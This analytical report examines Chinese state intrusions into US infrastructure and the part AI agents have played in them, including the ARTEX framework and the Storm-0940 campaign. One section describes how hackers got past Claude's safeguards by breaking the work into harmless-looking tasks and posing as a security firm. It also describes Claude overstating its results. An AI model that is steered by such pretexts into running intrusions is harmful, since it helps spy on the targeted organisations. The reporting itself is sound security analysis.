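Haugh saw nothing in Littleton worth stealing for economic or intelligence purposes, so he concluded that "the only value would be for use in a crisis or a conflict". He also took the case as proof that every American target is on China's list. Lawler's explanation was that "we had a hole and they found it." Both explanations could be true. Haugh thinks China probably scans millions of American devices a day, and a scan would find an unpatched firewall wherever it was. The hackers could then have kept the access in case it became useful. If so,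 the Littleton case shows that China's hackers will take an easy opening, but not that anyone in Beijing chose the town.

The break-in didn't cut off power or contaminate the water, and Dragos says the hackers took no sensitive customer data. The utility had to rebuild its whole network, with free help from CISA. CBS News described how hackers who controlled the water system could have poisoned the supply, but these hackers never had that control. Someone who read only the title of SecurityWeek's *China’s Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days* might imagine something much bigger than a break-in at the servers of one small-town utility.

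### Salt Typhoon's spying through telephone companies

Salt Typhoon's name resembles Volt Typhoon's because Microsoft calls all Chinese state groups "Typhoon", but its best-known campaign was ordinary espionage on a very large scale. The hackers broke into hundreds of companies, including AT&T, Verizon and Charter, to collect phone records and intelligence on senior US officials, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026). They also obtained senior officials' calls and text messages, according to SecurityWeek's *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure*.

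The purpose of the phone company intrusions is easier to infer, because the hackers took the kind of data a spy agency wants. In August 2025, CISA (2025) announced another joint advisory and said Chinese state hackers were breaking into networks around the world "to Feed Global Espionage Systems". The agencies drew on investigations in several countries. They said only that this activity overlapped with what private firms call Salt Typhoon, because companies and governments group intrusions differently.

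T-Mobile suffered much less than its competitors. Its security chief, Jeff Simon, and three colleagues had been searching for intruders for months. In 2024 they traced the hackers to one system in a data center in Bellevue, Washington, and cut its cable.

Telephone networks count as critical infrastructure, so a headline about "hackers in critical infrastructure" could refer to either Salt Typhoon or Volt Typhoon. Salt Typhoon has done more damage so far, since it stole secrets that cannot be taken back. Volt Typhoon has done little known damage but could do a great deal in a war. US officials regard Volt Typhoon as an unacceptable provocation, while Salt Typhoon's spying resembles what American agencies do to their own adversaries.

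The distinction depends on what the hackers have done so far, and they could change what they do. Someone with deep access to a phone company can listen to calls one year and shut down service the next. In May 2026, CISA warned that intruders in telecommunications networks might cut off customers' phone and internet service, according to The Washington Times.

About four years before November 2026, the government received a warning that poor security at the telephone companies had put national networks in a "perilous" situation, according to *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026).

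Some of the evidence against China in this case is weak. A House investigation found that three state-owned Chinese carriers had kept equipment and network connections in the United States despite federal crackdowns. One of their networks appeared in routes to servers that Salt Typhoon used, according to *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Chinese experts quoted in the state newspaper Global Times replied that such claims lacked a factual basis and showed a misunderstanding of how global communications work (Chen, 2026, *US Congress ‘Salt Typhoon’ report politicizes cybersecurity, lacks technical evidence*). They have a point about the routes, because internet traffic crosses many companies' networks and a carrier can pass along a hacker's data without knowing it, but the attribution of Salt Typhoon doesn't depend on those routes.

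### Hijacked routers and the problem of attribution

Volt Typhoon's hackers connect to American utilities through other people's hijacked devices, so the connection appears to come from, say, a dentist's office in Ohio rather than from China. For a time they relied on hundreds of home and small-office routers in the United States, most of them Cisco and NetGear models so old that the manufacturers no longer fixed their security flaws.

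In December 2023, with a court's permission, the FBI deleted the hackers' software from those routers and cut the routers off from the rest of the network. The Justice Department announced the operation on January 31, 2024, in *U.S. government disrupts botnet People's Republic of China used to conceal hacking*. The protection was temporary, because a router became open to infection again if its owner restarted it. The operation also took away the hackers' means of hiding but did not remove them from any utility they had already entered.

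In October 2026 researchers described a second network, called Silent Train, which Volt Typhoon had used to get into hundreds of critical infrastructure networks, according to *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026). It had been carrying traffic since late 2023, around the time of the FBI's operation. Each chain of hijacked routers lasted a few hours and then disappeared without a trace, according to *Pendant trois ans, des pirates chinois ont utilisé des routeurs piratés* ("For three years, Chinese hackers used hijacked routers") (Loupia, 2026).

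Silent Train's targets included telephone companies and US military contractors, which hold many secrets, so Volt Typhoon may do more ordinary spying than the 2024 advisory implied. *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) also cites unnamed sources who said the operation had affected Energy Department facilities and utilities. That claim is weaker than the findings about the routers, which came from published research.

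Other Chinese groups also work through networks of hijacked devices. In April 2026, agencies from ten countries, including the United States, Germany and Japan, issued a joint warning about the practice, *Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which led the work, believes that most hackers linked to China now use such networks. A Chinese company, Integrity Technology Group, managed one of them, Raptor Train, which had infected more than 200,000 devices.

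Shared networks make attribution harder. Several groups may use one network, and some networks also have legitimate customers, so the address of a hijacked router no longer identifies the hacker behind it. Investigators must rely more on how intruders behave once inside, and intruders who live off the land leave less evidence. This is a reason for caution when someone names a Chinese group within hours of a break-in.

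They should also not assume that every Chinese operation is Volt Typhoon. Jones (2026) reports in *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* that in August 2026 US authorities disrupted a years-long campaign that used hijacked devices against important industries and federal agencies. The campaign resembled Volt Typhoon's work, but the NCSC's findings show that resemblance is not enough to identify a group.

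### How much access remains

US officials do not know how many organizations Volt Typhoon has entered, and they have said that any figure is probably too low. The FBI's list of about 200 organizations dates from November 2023. Even a complete list would mix very different cases, such as a port whose control systems the hackers could reach and a water department where they had only seen the email server. It would also include victims like Littleton that have since removed the hackers.

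Rob Lee, the chief executive of Dragos, said in early 2026 that the group was still very active and that there were compromised sites in the United States and other NATO countries that "we will never find", according to The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities*. Several of the largest electricity companies can find and remove the hackers, but Lee doubts that most water utilities ever will. His company sells the tools for doing this, but his view is plausible given how little Littleton could do on its own.

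Dragos also reported two changes in how the hackers worked. A separate team, which it calls Sylvanite, was breaking into utilities and handing the access to Volt Typhoon. During 2025, Volt Typhoon had also begun to interact directly with devices connected to operational networks and to steal sensor data. The 2024 advisory, by contrast, had described hackers who were mostly inactive once inside a network. If Dragos is right, the threat to physical equipment has grown, though the company reported preparation, not sabotage.

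At least one US official has argued that Volt Typhoon's campaign was "not successful". Outside researchers generally disagree, though the official could be right about the most important sites even if the hackers remain in many others.

The government's plans have become less optimistic. In 2024 CISA's director, Jen Easterly, said its teams had "found and eradicated" intrusions in several sectors. In May 2026 the agency started CI Fortify, a program that prepares utilities to disconnect from outside networks in an emergency, keep essential services running and restore damaged systems. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the program tells operators to assume that in a conflict attackers "will have some access to the OT network". This is a cautious planning assumption, not a finding that Chinese hackers have access to every utility's control systems.

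Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, denied that the program was a response to any one country and also mentioned alleged Russian attacks in Poland, according to The Record's *New CISA initiative aims for critical infrastructure to operate offline during cyberattacks*. Even so, the first link on the program's website led to the 2024 advisory on Volt Typhoon.

### The "Expedition Cloud" documents

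Almost everything public about Volt Typhoon comes from the victims' side. Leaked Chinese documents give a rare view of the preparations. The blog NetAskari was the first to report on them, and its *Critical strike* describes a training system called Expedition Cloud, which the Chinese security company CyberPeace designed around 2021. Recorded Future News followed in February 2026 with a longer investigation in The Record, *Leaked technical documents show China rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbors’ critical infrastructure*.

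The system lets trainees practice on copies of real foreign networks, including those of power and transportation companies. One team explores the copy to find ways in, and a second team uses those findings to attack it. The system records every step so that instructors can compare methods. Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security company SentinelOne, said hackers can map a real network, leave, rehearse on a replica and return later knowing exactly where to go. That would be one reason to steal data about a utility's control systems long before using it.

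The files came from an unsecured server that had apparently collected them from a developer's infected computer. Independent experts told Recorded Future News they were highly confident that the files were authentic because they contained so much varied technical material. It is less clear who ordered the system. NetAskari identifies the client as the Ministry of Public Security, China's national police, partly from a contact list in the files. But the written requirements have no letterhead or signature, and Recorded Future News found that the documents do not name the agency. The experts it consulted had no doubt that the client was part of the Chinese state.

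The documents concern China's opponents around the South China Sea and in Indochina. They contain no replica of an American utility and no link to Volt Typhoon. But they are good evidence that someone in the Chinese state has prepared to attack foreign infrastructure, which makes the American agencies' interpretation of Volt Typhoon more believable. Some of the experts also thought the system's detailed records could one day help train AI to run attacks.

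### China's denials and the Geneva meeting

The Chinese government denies hacking American infrastructure. When Britain made a similar accusation, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China opposes hacking and fights it under the law. In private, Chinese officials used to tell their American counterparts that a criminal group was behind Volt Typhoon, according to the Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. Criminals who break into utilities usually want money, but Volt Typhoon's hackers waited for years without asking for any.

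The Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had taken a different line at a secret meeting with members of the outgoing Biden administration in Geneva the previous December. They had linked years of intrusions at American ports, water utilities and airports to growing US support for Taiwan. The remarks were "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", but most of the Americans in the room took them as a tacit admission and a warning about Taiwan, according to an unnamed former US official cited by the newspaper (quoted in Schneier (2025), *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*).

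Headlines that China "admitted" the attacks therefore go too far. The public has only an anonymous account of how most of one delegation interpreted a vague statement by the other. Still, the attribution to China was already fairly strong, and Chinese officials who had always blamed criminals had little reason to bring up Taiwan unless they wanted the Americans to connect it to the attacks.

The meeting may be better evidence of China's purpose. Hackers who planned only a surprise attack would gain nothing from hints that led the Americans to search harder. But a government that wanted to deter the United States from defending Taiwan would need Washington to know that American utilities were at risk. The American officials believed China was sending that warning, which fits Rounds's explanation better than Haugh's. China could also have begun the intrusions for wartime use and decided to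 use them as a threat after the United States found them.

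## Judging what AI has added to the intrusions

Volt Typhoon's hackers moved through the networks of American utilities by typing commands themselves. Since November 2025, investigators have described other Chinese campaigns in which AI agents did much of that work, which lets hackers attack far more organizations at once. Almost all the public evidence concerns email accounts, cloud services and government databases, and very little concerns the control systems of power and water companies.

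### The Chinese campaign that used Claude

In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, an account of hackers who had used its Claude model against about 30 organizations. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic had noticed the activity in mid-September. It closed the hackers' accounts, warned the affected organizations and said with high confidence that the group worked for the Chinese state.

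The hackers chose the targets and built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. To get around Claude's safeguards, they split the job into small tasks that looked harmless and pretended to be a security company testing its clients' defenses. Claude then explored networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and sorted through the stolen data. People stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign, for example to approve the move from exploring a network to breaking in. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work.

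The hackers succeeded against only a small number of the 30 targets. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the hackers had to spend time checking its results. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The 80 to 90 percent figure can mislead because the steps in a break-in aren't equally important. If a model sends 2,000 requests to a network while a person makes six decisions, the model has done 99.7 percent of the steps, but the six decisions may still determine whether the operation succeeds. Ordinary scanning programs, which hackers have used for decades, would also account for a large share of the steps. A more useful measure would be how many people and hours the campaign would have needed without Claude, but Anthropic said only that it would have taken a human team a very long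 time.

Several outside researchers were skeptical and complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces, such as internet addresses, that would let others check its account or look for the same hackers in their own networks. Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group told Ars Technica he didn't believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Anthropic also corrected its description of the attack's speed, from Claude making thousands of requests per second to thousands in all, often several per second.

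Anthropic stood to gain from the story because it sells AI for network defense and wants tighter controls on Chinese access to chips. But it also admitted that spies had used its product to break into other organizations, which is awkward for a company that advertises its attention to safety. The general claim that state hackers were handing routine work to AI agents became easier to believe in autumn 2026, when other companies described the same thing. Outsiders still cannot check the percentage or the attribution.

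### How ARTEX works

The hackers in the Claude case had to build their own system, but from July 2026 anyone could download one called ARTEX. It is an open-source framework for penetration testing, which means breaking into a computer system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. An account called Autumn-27 released it on the code-sharing site GitHub. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) reports that the Wall Street Journal identified the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese cybersecurity engineer.

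A user gives ARTEX a goal, which a planner agent divides into tasks and assigns to worker agents. The workers carry out the tasks with existing testing tools and report back, and the planner uses the results to decide what to try next. Several workers can try different approaches at the same time, so one failure doesn't delay the rest.

ARTEX has no AI model of its own. The user connects it to an outside language model, which does the reasoning (Constantin, 2026, *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*). The same copy of ARTEX therefore becomes more capable when connected to a better model. The model need not be Chinese, even though ARTEX's developer is.

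ARTEX mostly tries publicly known flaws that the victim hasn't fixed. Microsoft found no new attack techniques in it. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) says this whole class of tools adds speed and scale without changing hackers' methods or the flaws they target. Hackers can use such tools to attack more organizations and try more ways into each one.

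The speed has drawbacks. ARTEX sends many different requests in a short time and by default does nothing to hide them, so defenders can often recognize an attack from the burst of traffic, although they may have only minutes to react. Joe Lin, chief executive of Twenty, an American company that develops offensive cyber tools, said that users of such tools are "trading off on stealth" and on depth.

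Li said on October 8 that criminals had misused his tool, denied responsibility for what they did with it and announced he would publish no more versions. By then other developers had copied the code. At least one Chinese company now sells access to a version of it, and CISA lists four similar tools alongside ARTEX. Governments could therefore do little about these attacks by acting against one programmer.

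### Storm-0940 and the attacks on cloud accounts

The most detailed public account of a state-linked group using ARTEX is Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026), published on October 21. It covers Storm-0940, which has been active since 2021 and usually steals data. Microsoft gives temporary "Storm" names to groups it is still trying to identify. It describes this one as aligned with the Chinese state, so the hackers could be government employees, contractors or people with looser ties to the state.

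The group first tried to guess the passwords to 327 accounts at eight organizations over four days ending on October 14, according to *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026). Microsoft counted more than 151,000 attempts, with a peak of 2,900 a minute, and all of them failed.

The peak rate makes this campaign sound more formidable than it was. The 151,000 attempts over four days averaged about 26 a minute. Nearly 98 percent of the responses were lockouts, in which the system rejects any password after too many wrong ones, so only about 3,000 attempts had any chance of succeeding. Microsoft had described a much more careful operation in October 2024, in which Storm-0940 used passwords gathered through hijacked home routers that usually tried each account only once a day.

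The next day the group turned to ConnectWise, whose Cloud Backup service stores copies of its customers' Microsoft and Google data. Customers had given the service permission to read their accounts. The hackers stole the service's credentials and used them to target those accounts, so they no longer had to guess passwords. Security specialists call this a supply-chain attack because the intruder reaches the victims through a supplier they trust.

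Microsoft says the group used ARTEX to reach more than 2,250 "tenants", the separate areas that organizations have in Microsoft's cloud, at up to 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute. Reaching a tenant doesn't mean breaking into it, and Microsoft did not say how many customers the hackers compromised. It also cautioned that a successful sign-in doesn't prove that they took data. In some tenants, the agents also changed accounts and permissions so that the hackers could return. ConnectWise shut down several services on October 17 and began restoring them four days later.

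Microsoft's broader findings cover attacks since September on government, defense, finance, energy and other organizations. In several cases the hackers went from picking a target to gaining privileged, or administrator-level, access in less than three hours. Most of their targets kept them out, but they gained lasting privileged access at "many" organizations, as Greig reported.

If an intrusion takes three hours, a company whose security staff work nine to five on weekdays could lose control of its accounts on a Saturday evening and not find out until Monday. Skilled hackers could sometimes move that fast before AI, but a few people couldn't do it at many companies at once or keep going without sleep.

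Microsoft tied the ConnectWise attack to Storm-0940 by matching internet addresses that ConnectWise published with addresses from its own investigations. The match is good evidence that the same people carried out both sets of attacks, unless several groups were sharing the addresses. It doesn't show where those people work, so readers have to rely on Microsoft's five years of tracking the group for that.

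### Why a low success rate can still pay

The failures in these campaigns are less reassuring than they look. The number of break-ins a hacker can expect is the number of targets multiplied by the chance of getting into each one:

expected break-ins = N × p

Suppose a team of people can attack 20 organizations a month and gets into 20 percent of them, which is four. With AI agents, the team attacks 2,000 a month and gets into only 1 percent, which is 20. Its success rate is much lower, but it has five times as many victims. These numbers are invented, but Storm-0940 also made many attempts, failed at most of them and still had a good many victims.

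The benefit of attacking more targets depends on what the hackers want. A spy agency that collects secrets from any ministry or chip company it can enter gains a lot. Hackers who have to get into one particular port before a war gain much less because they have only one target, and a noisy attack might lower their chance of getting in by alerting the port's staff.

### Other groups that use ARTEX

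Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026), a follow-up from November 25, names six groups that had used the tool to speed up work they were already doing, including Storm-0940, Salt Typhoon and another Chinese state group, Crystal Typhoon. The groups use ARTEX to explore networks, attack passwords and exploit flaws in web applications. Microsoft also said the tool can go from exploration to lasting privileged access "in a matter of minutes", depending on its settings and the quality of the target's defenses.

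Salt Typhoon had already spied successfully on telephone companies before it used ARTEX, and it could probably have continued without AI. Microsoft's finding therefore supports the view that AI is making capable hackers more productive, but it offers little evidence on whether AI has enabled intrusions they could not have carried out before.

Microsoft's list also includes North Korean groups and criminals who want money, according to Greig (2026) in *Microsoft: China's Salt Typhoon hackers are using Artex*. Attacks with ARTEX on banks in South Korea and companies in Japan caused national scandals. Traces of the tool in a network are therefore poor evidence that the intruder was Chinese, let alone sent by the Chinese government.

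In October, the security company CrowdStrike said a group connected to China had used ARTEX against more than 200 organizations, including foreign ministries on several continents and American defense companies, chip companies and think tanks. Like Microsoft's figure of 2,250 tenants, this is the number of targets, and the number of victims may be much smaller.

### The breaches at US agencies in autumn 2026

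On November 24, The New York Times reported that hackers had entered a computer system used by the CIA and at least two other agencies, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Breaches at the FBI and the Agriculture Department had become public the week before. On December 4, the newspaper reported that officials had become more confident that hackers tied to China were responsible (AsiaOne, *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*, 2026).

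| System | What the hackers exposed | Evidence that they used ARTEX | Evidence of a link to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analysis system used by the CIA, the intelligence director's office and the geospatial agency | Some unclassified information; no classified material | Unnamed officials believe it; no public confirmation | Culprit unknown in November; "most likely" China-linked by December, according to unnamed officials |
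| FBI's National Crime Information Center | Not public | Likely, according to some officials and experts | Likely, according to some officials and experts |
| Agriculture Department | Not public; some internal applications went offline | Likely, according to some officials and experts | Likely, according to some officials and experts |

The breach involving the CIA, which sounds the worst, was of a system for open-source intelligence, the analysis of material such as social media posts, satellite pictures and commercial data. People familiar with the matter told the Times it was unclear exactly what information the hackers had obtained. An official in the intelligence director's office said the breach had not disrupted any critical capability. *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026) also cites a person who said the agencies had resolved the problem and that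 it did not affect classified systems.

Unclassified data can still be valuable. The Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026), a reprint of the November article, points out that commercial data can be very revealing when combined with other collections. For instance, a file of phone locations might show who regularly visits a military base. Nobody has publicly reported that the hackers took anything like that.

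The FBI database may be more sensitive. Police forces across the country use it to share information about criminal suspects, and a foreign spy agency might want to know whether American police are looking for one of its people. President Trump appeared to confirm the breach in a phone interview on November 21, saying "it's not good". The next day Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said on television that the FBI was handling the matter in the ordinary course and that there was no cause for alarm.

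Less is public about the Agriculture Department. A department employee described a cybersecurity incident that led to some internal applications going offline. It isn't clear whether the hackers shut them down or the department did so as a precaution.

The attribution is weaker for these breaches than for Volt Typhoon. CISA and its partners published the February 2024 advisory under their own names and described what they had found inside victims' networks. In the new cases, the claims come from officials who spoke to the Times anonymously. IANS's *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool* (2026) reports that none of the agencies had publicly said who was responsible as of the evening of December 4.

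Some of the early reasoning was also weak. In November two people familiar with the investigation said initial signs, including the use of ARTEX, pointed to China, but criminals and North Korean hackers were by then using copies of the same tool. Officials may have found much better evidence since, and the Times also had research by SpyCloud, a Texas security company, on a server the hackers appear to have rented. The change from "do not know" to "most likely" in ten days suggests that investigators learned something, though the public can't tell what.

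China's embassy in Washington replied that Beijing opposes the use of cybersecurity issues "to smear China". The embassy usually answers such accusations this way, so the reply is hardly evidence for or against them. Dakota Cary, the China specialist who also commented on the Expedition Cloud documents, told the Times that China's security services are often among the first to adopt a better hacking tool. His remark makes Chinese involvement more plausible but doesn't link China to any of these three breaches.

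It is also unclear whether anyone singled out these agencies. IANS notes that the activity may have been opportunistic probing of a kind officials have seen before. An automated tool that tries thousands of organizations will sometimes get into a well-known one. If that happened here, the breaches show that government systems had unfixed weaknesses but reveal less about Chinese plans than a headline about the CIA would suggest.

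### The warnings from CISA, the FBI and European agencies

The agencies' public warnings are more cautious than the newspaper reports. In its alert of November 30, CISA said it had responded to "numerous" incidents involving AI hacking tools at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organizations. It blamed no country and named no victims. A spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies were affected, according to *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026).

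On December 5, the FBI issued its own notice, extending its November 13 warning about ARTEX to similar AI tools (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). The bureau named neither the hackers nor the organizations they attacked. It had not publicly blamed China, though a reader could easily conclude that it had, because the notice came out a day after the Times article.

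According to the FBI, the AI agents combine several small configuration mistakes to gain administrator control. One mistake might expose a forgotten web page, and another might leave a password where that page can access it. A human hacker could do the same but might not bother to try so many approaches that fail. The FBI recommends that organizations automatically cancel stolen credentials and isolate affected computers, then have staff review the decision afterward. This advice implies that the FBI thinks people are now often too slow to contain an attack.

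CISA's advice follows from its finding that AI tools make old methods faster. The agency urges organizations to take systems off the internet where they can, install security updates promptly, require a second proof of identity that a fake login page can't steal, and give each account only the permissions it needs. It considers these layered defenses even more important now that hackers can reach more targets.

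Swiss, Italian and German agencies have described the same familiar methods and greater speed, according to Otto (2026), in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*. The agreement among four governments is fairly strong evidence about the attacks they noticed, although they probably share information and may all be missing the same things. Hackers who use AI quietly, for example to study stolen documents or write one very good program, would leave far fewer signs than an ARTEX attack does.

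Familiar methods can still cause serious trouble when attacks come more often. A small organization may cope with one competent intruder a year by calling in outside help. It would struggle much more if AI agents tested all its systems every week, and the outside help would be busy with other organizations under attack.

### Cloud data and physical equipment

Official language makes it hard to tell whether AI has made attacks on power and water more dangerous. In the United States, "critical infrastructure" includes banks, hospitals and government offices as well as power stations. The FBI's notice mentions attacks on "critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement", which could describe the theft of police records. CISA's phrase "critical infrastructure organizations" covers both a power company's billing office and its control room.

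The documented ARTEX cases mainly involved login pages, cloud accounts, web applications and databases. An intruder in any of these can do severe damage by stealing information or locking people out. But nobody has publicly shown that hackers used ARTEX to open a circuit breaker or change the treatment of drinking water. In the closest known case, which prompted the August 2026 warning about Siemens controllers, unidentified hackers used AI-generated scripts against industrial equipment.

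Several alarming failures in November 2026 were probably not attacks. The National Security Agency's internal classified network was down for days, but officials said a cyberattack was not the cause. A technical fault, which officials attributed to router maintenance, grounded flights across the country. Skinner reports that officials gave technical explanations for most of the recent disruptions, though not for the one at the Agriculture Department. On the evidence so far, the grounded flights do not belong on a list of AI attacks on infrastructure.

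Automation has made more difference to attacks on the cloud than to attacks on water plants. Thousands of organizations use the same Microsoft login system, so an agent that learns to attack one can repeat the method on the next. Water plants differ much more from one another, so an intruder has to learn which controller runs which pump at each plant. A careless command may do nothing except alert the operators.

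AI could still make the earlier stages of a physical attack easier. Hackers often enter a utility through its office network or an internet-facing device, and ARTEX was designed to find weaknesses in systems like these. Volt Typhoon's hackers got into Littleton's utility about two months after the manufacturer of its firewall released a fix. With AI agents scanning the internet day and night, waiting two months to install a fix is riskier for a utility than it was in 2023. A language model could also read stolen wiring plans much faster than an engineer.

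Volt Typhoon is not among the six groups Microsoft named in November. Microsoft didn't present the list as complete, but the group has good reason to avoid a tool like ARTEX. It has kept its access to some American networks for years by making its activity look like an ordinary employee's, and a burst of several thousand requests could quickly expose it. Someone could modify a copy of ARTEX to work slowly and use only the victim's own tools. If hackers did that inside a utility, defenders would lose the burst of traffic that now makes these attacks easiest to recognize.

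## Testing whether the intrusions support the case for a race

The Chinese intrusions are good evidence that China is preparing to harm the United States in a war, but much weaker evidence about Chinese AI. Most of the security holes the hackers used would have existed no matter how good the Pentagon's AI was. Yet American officials and executives often mention the hackers and the AI race in the same speech, as if the hacking proved the need for the race.

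### How politicians and companies use the intrusions

The early warnings were mainly about what the hackers could do with their access. On January 31, 2024, FBI Director Christopher Wray told the House committee on China that the hackers were preparing to "wreak havoc and cause real-world harm to American citizens", according to the Washington Examiner's *FBI director warns Chinese hackers determined to ‘wreak havoc’* (2024).

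By 2026, speakers were regularly discussing the hackers and AI together. On April 21, Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's head of cyber policy, told the House Armed Services Committee that China was prepositioning itself in infrastructure and would use AI to speed up its operations. Sutton (2026) wanted the United States to adopt AI quickly enough "to outpace our adversaries". She cited both Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon as preparation for conflict, although Salt Typhoon is best known for spying.

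At a House hearing on June 4, Representative Andy Ogles asked his colleagues to imagine the Chinese hackers in the power grid "armed with a model that finds and exploits unknown flaws". Sandra Joyce of Google said at the same hearing that she didn't think there was "a prize for second place in the AI race", and immediately went on to discuss China's prepositioning, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *ICYMI* (2026).

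Representative Michael McCaul drew the conclusion most directly. In July he led members of Congress in a war game set in the summer of 2027, in which China surrounds Taiwan and hackers attack American ports and railways. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026) quotes him as saying afterward that it was time to gain "a decisive American lead in the AI race". The organizers assumed China would have AI as good as Anthropic's Mythos, so the game could help members practice decisions but was not evidence that China would get such AI.

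In a law of July 2025, Congress gave US Cyber Command, which carries out the military's operations in computer networks, $250 million for AI. News reports differ on how much the same law provided for offensive cyber operations in the Pacific. CyberScoop put it at $1 billion and Defense One (2025) at $1 million. General Joshua Rudd, who heads both Cyber Command and the NSA, thanked senators in April 2026 for their investment in AI. In *Posture Statement*, Rudd (2026) also described China's efforts to "burrow into U.S. critical infrastructure systems" and said his forces were too small for the threat.

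In The Daily Signal's *AI Isn’t the Future of Our National Security. It’s the Present*, former officials Joseph Dunford, Frances Townsend and Michael Morell cite the 2024 warnings about Chinese hackers to argue that towns should welcome data centers. They write that the hackers had embedded "malicious code", although Volt Typhoon mostly used the victims' own tools and accounts.

Some companies argue for a race without mentioning the hackers. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which sells training data, told a House subcommittee in March 2026 that dependence on Chinese data for robots was "a critical infrastructure risk". Fenkell (2026) also said China had put 81 language models into PLA operations in half a year, but the newspaper article he cited was about AI in China's public sector. His testimony is about supply chains, so it shouldn't count as further evidence of Chinese hacking.

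### Four steps from a break-in to a race

The reasoning behind most of these statements has four steps:

1. China has hostile access to American systems.
2. China's AI makes that access more dangerous.
3. Chinese AI is therefore ahead of American AI, or close behind it.
4. The United States therefore needs stronger military AI.

The evidence for the first step is strong, especially for Volt Typhoon. It is weaker for the breaches at the FBI and other agencies in autumn 2026, which only anonymous officials have linked to China.

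The second step is partly right. AI agents do let hackers attack more organizations, but the AI doesn't have to be Chinese. Chinese state hackers used Claude in 2025, and Sutton himself cited a Google report that hackers were using Gemini, another American model, at every stage of their operations. Much of the testimony is also about what AI could do in the future. Jen Easterly, the former CISA director, spoke of "the potential for AI to amplify those capabilities", according to ChinaTechNews.

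The third step doesn't follow from the first two. Tests show that Chinese models trail American ones by only months, but this would be true even if Volt Typhoon had never existed. Some of the politicians and analysts most worried about China also describe it as behind. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute called it a "fast-following adversary" in his April testimony (Mahmood (2026), in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*). At the same hearing, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said that China was "dependent on our tech stack", as Quaggin reported in the South China Morning Post. McCaul said that China was "no longer months behind us", but also said at the same event that it was "three to five months behind us".

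The last step, that stronger military AI would have kept the hackers out, has the largest gap because nobody has shown it to be true. Towns and private companies run most of the networks that Volt Typhoon entered, and the Pentagon does not manage their firewalls. Jack Cable, who heads the security company Corridor, told the June hearing that state governments and infrastructure operators had "many basic vulnerabilities". New data centers would not fix problems such as overdue software updates at a water utility.

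### Why a break-in is a poor test of the attacker

Whether hackers get in depends on how good they are and on how good the defenses are. The formula that testers use to compare AI models also works as a rough picture of this:

P(break-in) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Here θ is the attacker's skill and b is the difficulty of the target. The chance of a successful break-in depends only on the difference between them. A mediocre hacker with a skill of 1 has a 73 percent chance against a neglected network with a difficulty of 0, and so does a brilliant hacker with a skill of 3 against a well-defended network with a difficulty of 2. Someone who knows only that the break-in succeeded can't tell which of these happened.

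Comparing victims of the same hackers helps separate the hackers' skill from the quality of the defenses. Salt Typhoon took far more from other telephone companies than from T-Mobile, whose security staff had been looking for intruders for months. The hackers were presumably just as skilled in both cases, so much of the difference probably came from the defenses. The Littleton break-in likewise shows only that Volt Typhoon could use a known flaw, which many criminals can do too.

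Reports that hackers used ARTEX are even weaker evidence about Chinese AI, because ARTEX works with models from any country. Investigators would have to find out which model the hackers used and test how much worse the attack would go with a different one. A successful attack with ARTEX and an American model would show that Chinese hackers can use American AI, which is a reason for American companies to watch their customers more closely.

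### The case for taking the intrusions seriously anyway

Supporters of a race can reasonably argue that the intrusions show what China wants to do with whatever AI it has, even if the break-ins reveal little about Chinese models. Few of the many countries that could build a hacking agent have spent five years keeping hidden access to American utilities. AI that let the same hackers reach more targets would add to the danger even if they learned no new methods.

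A lead of a few months might also give little protection to a utility that takes longer than that to fix its systems. Suppose an American model finds a flaw, the manufacturer releases a fix at once, and a Chinese model finds the same flaw some months later. The utility is then exposed for:

exposed time = T − L

A utility is never exposed if the American lead is longer than the time the utility takes to install the fix. Littleton still hadn't installed the fix for its firewall after eight months. With an American lead of four months, a utility that took eight months would be exposed for four, and extending the lead to six months would cut this to two. Installing the fix within one month would prevent any exposure with either lead.

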